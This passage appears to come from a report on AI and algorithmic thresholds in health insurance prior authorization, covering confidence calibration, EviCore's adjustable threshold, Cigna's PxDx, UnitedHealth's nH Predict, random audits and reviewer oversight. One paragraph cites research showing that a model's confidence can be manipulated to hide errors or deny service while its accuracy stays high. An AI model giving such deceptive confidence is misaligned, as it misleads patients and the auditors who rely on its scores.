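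According to the theorem in the title, raising the threshold never makes the automated cases less accurate, provided that no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. The hospital data met this condition. Accuracy rose from each band to the next, from 23 percent for scores below 0.30 to 94 percent for scores above 0.82. An insurer can check the condition by sorting its own labeled cases into bands and looking for exceptions. If answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right more often than those above 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove the more accurate answers from the automated cases.

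### When confidence is misleading

The cost rule works only if q is the real chance of being right. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 4.6 percentage points for Sonnet 5, 15.3 for GPT-5.4, and 25 to 26 for the three Gemini models. Earlier research summarized in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that models systematically overstate their confidence and that the confidence they state depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. A retrieval score like the one in the Optum system is even less suitable as a value for q, because it rates a passage, not the final decision.

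An insurer can use labeled cases to correct overconfidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 95 percent are right only 80 percent of the time, the software can replace 95 with 80. This makes the cost rule usable. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that correcting scores without changing their order does not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so GPT-5.4 would need just as much review as before.

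Reducing the amount of review requires a better way to identify likely errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of 136 patients' cases clinicians should check. To cut the remaining error rate to 5 percent, clinicians had to review about 82 percent of cases if they chose at random, 62 percent if they started with the model's least confident answers, and 45 percent if they used a score based on the evidence.

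Calibration can also differ between "yes" and "no" verdicts. Across the 16 systems in READY, the average stated confidence was 89 percent for both, but the "yes" verdicts were right 86 percent of the time and the "no" verdicts only 66 percent. An insurer should therefore calibrate approvals and denials separately, even before it considers the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Confidence scores can also mislead when plan language changes. If a plan rewrites a familiar clause to exclude a service it used to cover, software that has processed thousands of similar clauses may give its old answer with high confidence. Doku found a comparable failure in predictions of film ratings. The confidence score was based on how many earlier ratings the software had for the person and the film, but a large number of old ratings doesn't help when people's tastes have changed. On later ratings, dropping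 the least confident 10 percent of predictions reduced the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but dropping 25 percent raised it to 1.035.

Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not solve this. Measuring the disagreement among five separately trained models worked better. When Doku dropped the 25 percent of predictions on which the models disagreed most, the typical error fell from 1.024 to 1.001. Film ratings are only indirect evidence about insurance. As a simple precaution, an insurer could send all decisions that depend on new or changed clauses to a person until it has tested the software on those clauses.

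Sometimes most systems are confidently wrong about the same case. One audit in *CliniCARE-Bench* concerned a patient with cirrhosis who was admitted with confusion caused by the liver disease and had fluid in the abdomen. The answer depended on whether the fluid was infected, but the record contained no test of the fluid, so the right verdict was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78 and 100 percent. Comparing several models would not have helped much, because 12 of the 13 gave the same wrong answer.

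Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that developers can also manipulate a model's confidence to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. An insurer could use such a model to send certain patients' requests into a slow review queue. It could also move the threshold to save money, without changing the model.

### Random audits of automated decisions

Reviewers see only the cases below the threshold, so they never see the software's confident mistakes. Appeals expose only some of these mistakes, so an insurer has to draw a random sample of the decisions the software made alone and have qualified people decide those cases again without seeing the software's answers.

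How many cases are enough? If the software's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. So 299 cases without an error support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is under 1 percent. If the audit does find errors, the same claim needs a larger sample:

| Errors found | Cases needed to support an error rate under 1% |
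|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The insurer has to fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the numbers look good, the 95 percent no longer holds.

With the illustrative costs, denials required 99.5 percent confidence. To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5 percent, an insurer would need to review 598 cases and find no errors, which would cost $14,950 at $25 per review. It would need the same number of cases whether it automates 100,000 denials a year or a million. Sonnet 5 had only 264 automated cases in the READY test. Even if all of them had been right, they would have supported only an error rate below about 1.1 percent.

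Auditors make mistakes too. If they err in 2 percent of cases, perfect software would appear to make about six errors in a sample of 299. A panel should therefore check every disagreement between the auditor and the software.

A good overall result can also hide a high error rate on one plan. Suppose that a new plan accounts for 2 percent of automated decisions, and the software gets a fifth of that plan's decisions wrong but makes no mistakes on any other plan. The overall error rate is then 0.4 percent, and a random sample of 299 decisions would contain no errors about 30 percent of the time. The insurer should therefore sample new plans separately.

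An audit result also applies only to the system and the kinds of cases it covered. Under the READY rules, the insurer must run the whole test again if it adopts a new model or the mix of cases changes materially. If only the target, the cost of a review or the reviewers' assumed accuracy changes, the insurer can recalculate the threshold from its saved results.

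## EviCore's adjustable threshold

The READY researchers chose thresholds to meet an accuracy target, and a cost rule would set them by the harm each kind of mistake does. A company can also move a threshold to change how much it spends on care. Former employees said EviCore did this, according to *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), an investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum.

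EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, is the largest American company that decides prior authorization requests for insurers. It works for more than 100 insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Aetna, and its decisions affect about 100 million people. Insurers mostly send it requests for specialized and expensive care, such as scans, cancer treatment and heart procedures.

### An algorithm that can approve but not deny

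A doctor's office enters data about the patient, and EviCore's algorithm estimates the chance that the request will be approved. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the software can approve the request immediately. Otherwise, EviCore's nurses and doctors compare the request with the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can deny it.

Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the algorithm, which some insiders call "the dial", to send more requests to review. The company could review every request that scored below 95 percent if it wanted more denials, or only those below 75 percent if it wanted fewer. These figures are illustrations, and the article does not give any client's actual settings.

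The former employees gave several reasons for changing the threshold. One said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Others said that when EviCore's savings looked too small to justify the contract, it sometimes adjusted the algorithm without telling its clients. It also sent fewer cases to review when doctors or employers complained about denials and the insurer asked it to. Almost everyone the reporters interviewed spoke anonymously.

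### Moving the threshold from 75 to 95 percent

Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests with the invented scores below, and the reviewers' denial rate in each band stays the same wherever the company sets the threshold.

| Score | Requests | Denied if reviewed | Denials at a 75% threshold | Denials at a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 200 | 40% | 80 | 80 |
| 75% to just under 85% | 150 | 20% | 0 | 30 |
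| 85% to just under 95% | 250 | 10% | 0 | 25 |
| 95% or higher | 400 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 80 | 135 |

Raising the threshold triples the number of reviews, from 200 to 600, and adds 55 denials, an increase of 69 percent. Denials rise because people now review the 400 requests in the two middle bands, all of which the software previously approved, and deny some of them. The reviewers are no stricter than before, and a doctor still makes every denial.

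Human review protects patients when software proposes a denial. EviCore's software proposes only approvals, so a reviewer can only change the outcome from approval to denial.

Raising the threshold could make the reviewers look more lenient. At the lower threshold they deny 40 percent of the requests they read, and at the higher one they deny 22.5 percent. A regulator who monitored only that percentage would see an improvement, although a patient's overall risk of denial had risen from 8 to 13.5 percent.

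### EviCore's reply

Cigna told ProPublica in a statement on EviCore's behalf that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce doctors' paperwork. EviCore also said that it bases its decisions solely on its guidelines and doesn't interpret them differently for different clients.

Both statements are compatible with what the former employees described. If EviCore had no algorithm and its reviewers read all 1,000 requests, they would deny 143, so the software reduces denials at either threshold. The reviewers can also apply the same guidelines to every client while reading a larger share of one client's requests. So if two patients had the same condition and a score of 90 percent, the software could approve one patient's scan at once and send the other's to a reviewer, who might deny it.

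Cigna added that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. That may protect the reviewers from commercial pressure, but it does not prevent client contracts from influencing the algorithm.

Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that arbitrarily raising or lowering the amount of manual review did not appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a reviewer for reducing payments or approvals, because the law requires objective and thorough evaluations.

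### Are the extra denials correct?

A former EviCore account executive said that people can notice gray areas that the algorithm misses. If the 55 requests did not meet the criteria, the lower threshold had been producing 55 wrongful approvals.

To find out, an auditor would need to know how many of the 400 newly reviewed requests were medically necessary and how many of those the reviewers refused. Here are two possibilities, both with reviewers who catch 90 percent of the unnecessary requests:

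| | Mostly correct denials | Mostly wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary requests among the 400 | 50 | 20 |
| Unnecessary requests denied | 45 | 18 |
| Necessary requests among the 400 | 350 | 380 |
| Necessary requests denied | 10 | 37 |
| Total extra denials | 55 | 55 |
| Wrongful share of the extra denials | 18% | 67% |

EviCore's counts of reviews and denials would be identical in the two cases.

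The share of denials that are wrongful also tends to grow as the threshold rises, because high-scoring requests are less likely to deserve a denial. If 98 of 100 requests are necessary, reviewers who err in 5 percent of cases will correctly deny about 2 and wrongly deny about 5.

Reviewers may also be less careful when they have more requests to review. Gail Miller, a physician who joined EviCore in 2018, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. If the company tripled the number of reviews without hiring anyone, the denial rates in the example would probably change.

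Since appeals can't settle the question, outside physicians should judge a random sample of requests from the affected bands, including ones the software approved. They should apply the plan's coverage rules and not just EviCore's guidelines, which may be wrong. A 2018 Medicare audit found that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients of one insurer.

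Even outside experts can disagree about which test a patient should have. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for John Cupp, a 61-year-old man in Ohio who was short of breath and had swollen feet. It later approved a cheaper stress test, and he died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after having it. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts. Three considered the catheterization appropriate, and one would have chosen the stress test. ProPublica's article does not indicate that a threshold change had sent Cupp's request to review.

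### Contracts that reward lower spending

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate for reviewing requests. Others use what the industry calls a risk contract, under which EviCore takes over responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore keeps the cost below that, EviCore pockets the difference or splits it with the insurer. A former executive said that profit margins were far higher on these contracts. (Medicare's WISeR trial also ties its vendors' pay to the spending they avert.)

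The same threshold change can therefore cost EviCore money under one contract and earn it money under another. Suppose each denied procedure would have cost $1,000, each review costs EviCore $25, and patients receive no other care instead. The 55 extra denials would then save $55,000, and the 400 extra reviews would cost EviCore $10,000.

| Contract | EviCore's direct gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Flat rate | $10,000 loss |
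| Risk contract, savings split equally | $17,500 gain |
| Risk contract, EviCore keeps all savings | $45,000 gain |

These amounts are the same whether 18 or 67 percent of the extra denials are wrongful, unless patients appeal. Even under a flat rate, EviCore has an incentive to deny care, because a client that sees no savings may leave. EviCore promises insurers in its marketing that they will pay out $3 less for every $1 they spend on its services.

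Public figures do not show how much the threshold has affected denials. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish their denial rates, EviCore has refused almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021. Medicare Advantage plans refused about 7 percent in 2022, but they review a broader range of services, so the comparison is weak.

EviCore's denial rate for cardiac imaging in Vermont's Medicaid program ranged from 6.1 percent in one three-month period to almost 15 percent in another. Changes to the threshold could cause such swings, but so could changes in what doctors request. Vermont's cardiology requests fell by 38 percent in just over a year. EviCore attributes such declines to doctors making fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is checking. Doctors reply that the process also discourages legitimate requests, which a count of denials would not include.

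EviCore does not appear to have steadily increased denials for one of its largest clients, CVS, which owns Aetna. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), EviCore handles more than 60 percent of CVS's prior authorization requests, and denial rates for the services it handled there remained stable from 2019 to 2022. These figures do not rule out adjustments for other clients or brief changes within a year.

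### UnitedHealthcare's automatic authorization model

*Refusal of Recovery* is mainly about how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, handled requests for care after a hospital stay. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after examining more than 280,000 pages of company documents.

In March 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee heard a presentation on an "auto authorization model". The model sorted requested procedures into those the software could approve and those it would hold for staff, based on how often the company denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much money an automatic approval would save in reviewers' time. If a high denial rate makes review more likely, services that reviewers have wrongly denied will keep going to reviewers, who may deny them again.

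According to the committee's April minutes, early tests had led to faster handling and more denials. The explanation in the minutes for the extra denials was "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", which would mean that they corrected wrongful approvals. That may be true, but the published excerpts do not include the size of the increase or any mention of a check by outside physicians. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials. In May, the committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether some automatic decisions should go to staff instead. Members also worried about the cost of more manual review.

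UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Based on the figures for each type of facility, denials rose from about 22,000 a year to about 74,500. The report does not establish that the model caused this, and in 2021 UnitedHealthcare also began moving management of this care to naviHealth, a company with the same parent. Over the same three years, its denial rate for all services barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so a regulator who had only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

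In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. According to an email, the aim was to make the correct decision early enough to avoid an appeal. But if an insurer corrects only the denials that patients are likely to contest, its overturn rate will fall while it continues to wrongly deny other patients.

### CVS's savings from approvals and denials

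A CVS presentation from October 2022 compared the savings from automatically approving stays in hospitals and other facilities with the savings from denying them. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each, while 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each.

At those averages, automatically approving one stay that staff would have denied cancels the savings from about 145 other automatic approvals. Under the cost rule, if CVS considered only its own costs, it would automate an approval only when the chance that staff would deny the stay was below 0.7 percent.

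CVS had already compared two settings for a single model in 2019, using past requests from Medicare Advantage members:

| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net financial result | About $3.6 million saved | More than $400,000 lost |

A "mistake" was an automatic approval of a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied. If the staff were wrong, the software's correct approval still counted as a mistake, and the cost of the patient's care as a loss.

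At the "Maximize savings" setting, the mistake rate was 5.2 percent for care after a hospital stay and 0.5 percent for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage admissions overall, but only 2 percent of admissions for care after a hospital stay. CVS told the subcommittee that it did not use these models to decide admissions during the years examined. It introduced one in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

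All three insurers rejected the Senate findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterized its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require greater scrutiny of this care. CVS said many of the documents were outdated or drafts and did not reflect final decisions. It also cited a perfect score in a recent Medicare audit. Humana called the report partisan and full of errors.

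### Developments since 2024

The 2026 HHS OIG reports also show how much results can depend on the contractor. In June 2024, naviHealth processed half of all requests for skilled nursing facilities at the 19 insurers studied. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Differences between patients might explain the gap in denial rates, but the reversals make naviHealth's first decisions hard to defend.

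HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation. HHS OIG lists it as unimplemented, with an update expected on December 7, 2026.

In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to all three insurers. In their letter to CVS, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), they asked for records since January 2023 on the company's use of algorithms and its handling of appeals. They also asked whether CVS still prohibits AI from making final denials. CVS said it would respond, according to a report by the news site STAT reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

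The senators incorrectly wrote in their letter that CVS denied 80 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation. MedCity News' *OIG* (2026) gives that figure for long-term care hospitals, and the letter itself later puts the rehabilitation rate at 50.7 percent.

None of the letter's 13 numbered requests mentions thresholds. The demand for all records on algorithms is broad enough to include them, but an insurer that never recorded its threshold changes would have little to hand over.

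### A log of threshold changes

If an auditor examined the 55 extra denials from the example one at a time, each could look proper, with a doctor's name, a guideline and a reason. Nothing in those files would reveal that the software would have approved all 55 requests a month earlier. Storing the score and threshold with each decision would expose the date of the change, but not who wanted it or why. For that, the company needs a separate log. An invented entry might look like this:

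| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and scope | March 1, MRI requests for one insurer |
| Change | Threshold raised from 75% to 95% |
| Requested by | Account manager |
| Approved by | Medical director |
| Reason | Savings below the contract target |
| Expected effect per 1,000 requests | 400 more reviews, 55 more denials |
| Actual effect per 1,000 requests | 400 more reviews, 70 more denials |
| Outside check | Physicians judged 24 of 60 sampled extra denials wrongful |

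The reason matters because the same change could be justified. If an audit had found many wrongful approvals among requests scoring between 75 and 95 percent, the company could cite that audit in the log, and the auditor could check it.

To estimate the effect of changing the threshold, the company can count how many of March's requests the old threshold would have approved automatically, then see how many of those the reviewers denied. Comparing total denials in February and March could mislead, since doctors may have requested different scans. The invented entry has 15 more denials than expected, so the reviewers may have become stricter or the forecast may have been wrong.

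The log should therefore also include changes to guidelines, training and reviewers' quotas. Humana denied 49.5 percent of requests for stays in long-term care hospitals in 2021 and 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021, it trained more than 100 reviewers in sessions that emphasized the high cost of these stays. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence showing whether predictive software contributed to the increase. The two years are also harder to compare because Humana had suspended some authorization requirements during the pandemic.

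The subcommittee recommended that CMS audit insurers whose denials rise sharply and require them to disclose how they use predictive technology. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report the software behind their authorization decisions, saying the value did not justify the extra effort. A log of threshold changes would take much less effort, because it needs one entry per change instead of one per patient.

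## Cigna and UnitedHealth: disputes over whether a person decided

EviCore's software can approve requests but not deny them. Cigna, which owns EviCore, has also used a system called PxDx that proposes denials for a doctor to sign. In separate lawsuits, patients accuse Cigna and UnitedHealth of leaving coverage decisions to software while promising that medical staff would make them.

### How PxDx worked

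The name is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described the system from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it accepted certain tests and procedures, and software compared the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim with this list. Cigna could pay matching claims automatically, while the rest went to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that submitting 50 took ten seconds.

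Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. One medical director denied 121,000 claims. Together, the doctors' denials took about 100 hours. At one decision every four minutes, the pace a former EviCore doctor described, the same denials would have taken about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

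As described, PxDx only checks whether two codes match, which a spreadsheet could do. It makes no predictions, doesn't read the doctor's notes, and always gives the same answer for the same pair of codes. The dispute is about what Cigna's doctors did when the codes didn't match, so a more capable AI model would not resolve it.

The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny cheap claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests on the list, so Cigna had often paid such claims. In 2014 it considered adding to the list a nervous-system test that it had been covering without review. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had needed to study each file, those denials would probably have cost more than they saved. Requiring a full review of such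 claims might therefore lead an insurer to pay most of them.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials, for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had found the deficiency his doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx denial.

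### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say that doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews take place after the patient has received care.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case, Cigna's lawyers call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, Cigna's coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. They do not list the patient's medical record. The two sides may therefore disagree more about whether this information was enough than about what the doctors read.

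If a coverage policy makes payment depend only on two codes, reading the patient's record would not change the decision, so a quick check would be enough. But a code can leave out the reason for a test, especially when a doctor orders it to confirm a suspected condition. Then the doctor who signs the denial needs more information than the codes provide.

In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the lawsuit against Cigna to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied this promise. The judge held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button". At that stage of the case, the judge had to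 assume that the plaintiffs' description of PxDx was true.

The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their tests. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made the decisions, and Cigna could have broken its promise about who would make them even if every denial was medically correct.

One of the three remaining plaintiffs, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the lawsuit in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit about PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way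 in Connecticut.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

nH Predict makes a harder judgment than PxDx. It estimates how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth held staff to this estimate and used it to cut off coverage. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

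UnitedHealth replies that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations, so the case rests on a "faulty premise". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later but requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care to cover.

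Those records matter because an estimate can control a coverage decision even if the software never issues the decision itself. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days in a nursing facility, and a care coordinator thinks the patient needs 25. The estimate is only advice if the coordinator can recommend 25 days without consequences, but if coordinators who often exceed the estimates get poor evaluations, the coordinator has a reason to recommend 17.

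The court did not order UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules or source code behind nH Predict, so the plaintiffs will have difficulty measuring how accurate its estimates were. The plaintiffs can still use the documents to look for pressure on staff.

In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. The amendment adds a "filed-rate" defense, under which courts generally cannot award damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs had argued in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the defense came too late.

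### What the companies admit and the courts have found

In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The table separates the companies' admissions from the allegations and the courts' findings.

| | Cigna and PxDx | UnitedHealth and nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Doctors signed denials in bulk without reviewing each patient's claim | Staff followed the software's estimate instead of using their own judgment |
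| Admitted | Cigna denied some services for two plaintiffs, Rentsch and Abbas, after a PxDx review | UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019 |
| Found on the evidence so far | The claims of three of the six original plaintiffs never went through PxDx | UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals |
| Undecided | Whether the doctors' review was adequate | Whether nH Predict determines coverage |

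The Cigna case is named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, one of the three plaintiffs whose claims never went through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. An audit record open to patients would have shown them, before anyone sued, whether Cigna had used PxDx on their claims.

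The finding about nH Predict also means the software cannot explain UnitedHealth's part in the high denial rates HHS OIG found for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals.

### When the software is wrong or gives no answer

Neither lawsuit has yet produced evidence of how well the reviewers caught mistakes. An experiment with hospital clinicians gives some idea of how hard mistakes can be to catch. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment would have been better. They also tested a common remedy, withholding the software's doubtful predictions.

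The researchers recruited 259 clinicians and used 45 cases based on real patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians chose a treatment for each condition. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the software's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to mislead them.

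The results below cover only those misleading predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw the misleading predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered five of those points, almost entirely by preventing unneeded treatment. Clinicians still missed 42 percent of the needed treatments, about as many as when they saw the predictions and 11 percentage points more than without AI.

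This is surprising because a withheld prediction should have no influence. Suppose a patient has heart failure and pneumonia, and the software rates heart failure as likely but defers on pneumonia. The clinician now has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look hard enough for a second. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the displayed conditions come to mind more easily, or that clinicians take a deferral to mean the condition is absent. Clinicians could make that mistake even though everyone in that group had to confirm, before starting, that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. The experiment did not test which explanation is right.

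Experience with such software may help clinicians when its predictions are withheld. The rate of missed treatments then rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such software at work, compared with 13 points among those who never had. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

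The design has two other weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later mistakes. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. An insurer would have to rely on a confidence score alone, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

If the software's silence lowered reviewers' accuracy by 7 points, as it did in this experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's combined accuracy in the READY test would fall from 85.6 to about 83.5 percent. The 7-point drop was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

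The risk for an insurer lies in partly completed reviews. If the software marks four criteria as met and leaves the fifth blank, a reviewer may assume that the patient fails the fifth and wrongly deny the request. An insurer could hide all the software's findings until the reviewer has recorded an independent answer, but that would take longer, and the experiment did not test it.

### Reviewers who have to sign their decisions

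Naming reviewers might make them more careful. Taiwan's national health insurer tried it with doctors who check hospitals' and clinics' bills and refuse to pay for items they consider unnecessary. Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, took 1,457 cases that anonymous reviewers had judged in 2016 and had other reviewers judge them again in 2017, when the hospital or clinic would learn the name of any reviewer who refused payment. Senior doctors, who remained anonymous, assessed both decisions in 695 of the cases.

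| | Anonymous review | Signed review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the reviewer refused some payment | 33.6% | 13.7% |
| Decisions judged too harsh, of 695 | 77 | 18 |
| Decisions judged too lenient, of 695 | 28 | 89 |
| All decisions judged inappropriate, of 695 | 105 | 107 |

Signing made the reviewers more lenient, but not more accurate. They made 59 fewer decisions that were too harsh and 61 more that were too lenient. An insurer that considers wrongful denials much worse than wrongful approvals might still welcome the change. An official who looked only at the drop in denials could mistake the change for better judgment.

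The signed reviewers came from six specialties whose medical societies had volunteered, so they may not be typical. Under the new policy, a second reviewer also had to agree before the insurer refused payment. Wang and colleagues counted only the first reviewer's decisions, but knowing that a second reviewer would check them may have influenced the first.

Signing a denial may matter less to a reviewer when the recipient is a stranger. The Cigna medical director who signed van Terheyden's denial also denied about 60,000 other claims in a single month. In Taiwan, fellow doctors received the reviewers' names, and an internal study found that reviewers worried about peer pressure and offending senior physicians.

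### How to tell whether review is real

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1.2 seconds is long enough to read about five words. But an average can mislead, because a doctor who spends ten minutes on one claim and signs 499 others instantly also averages 1.2 seconds. An insurer should therefore report how many decisions took less time than it takes to read the relevant criteria and evidence. More time does not guarantee a good review. In the clinicians' experiment, the median participant spent about 20 minutes on nine cases, or roughly two minutes each, and many participants still followed wrong predictions.

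The review software should also log which documents the reviewer opened. If a denial depends on a patient's symptoms and the reviewer never opened the notes, the reviewer cannot have checked the symptoms. Some denials, such as those for duplicate claims, do not require the notes, so the insurer should specify in advance which documents each kind of decision needs. A reviewer can still consult the records and get the answer wrong, as happened in Van Terheyden's first appeal.

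A third measure is how often reviewers overrule the software. A rate near zero could mean the software is almost always right or that reviewers accept whatever it proposes. Because nH Predict gives a number of days, an auditor could compare its estimates with the dates coverage ended. If coverage nearly always ended on the predicted day, even for patients who recovered more slowly than expected, the staff were probably following the estimate.

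An insurer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding cases with known answers, called seeded cases, to their ordinary work. Some should contain a wrong proposed denial that reviewers can detect only by reading the medical record. Others should contain a correct denial, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every denial would get a perfect score. The reviewers should not be able to tell the test cases from real ones, and the insurer must make sure that no real patient receives a letter about them.

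The results make the overrule rate much more informative. Let w be the share of proposed denials that are wrong, d the share of wrong denials that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct denials that they mistakenly overturn. The overrule rate is then

o = w × d + (1 − w) × f

and solving for w gives

w = (o − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose that reviewers overrule 5 percent of proposed denials. On the seeded cases, they catch 40 percent of the wrong denials and overturn 1 percent of the correct ones. Then w, the share of proposed denials that are wrong, is 0.04 ÷ 0.39, or about 10 percent. Of every 1,000 proposed denials, about 103 are wrong. Reviewers catch 41 of these and overturn another 9 that were correct, which accounts for the 50 they overrule. The other 62 wrongful denials go out with a doctor's signature. The estimate is reliable only if the seeded cases are about as difficult as the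 software's real mistakes.

If a reviewer catches all of 29 seeded errors, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer's true catch rate on such errors is above 90 percent. A lower score may simply mean that the cases are difficult. In the clinicians' experiment, people made the right decision only 62 percent of the time without AI. The insurer should therefore give the same seeded cases to three groups of reviewers, showing one group the software's wrong answer, another no answer, and the third a message that the software has deferred. Differences between the groups would measure the software's influence on the reviewers.

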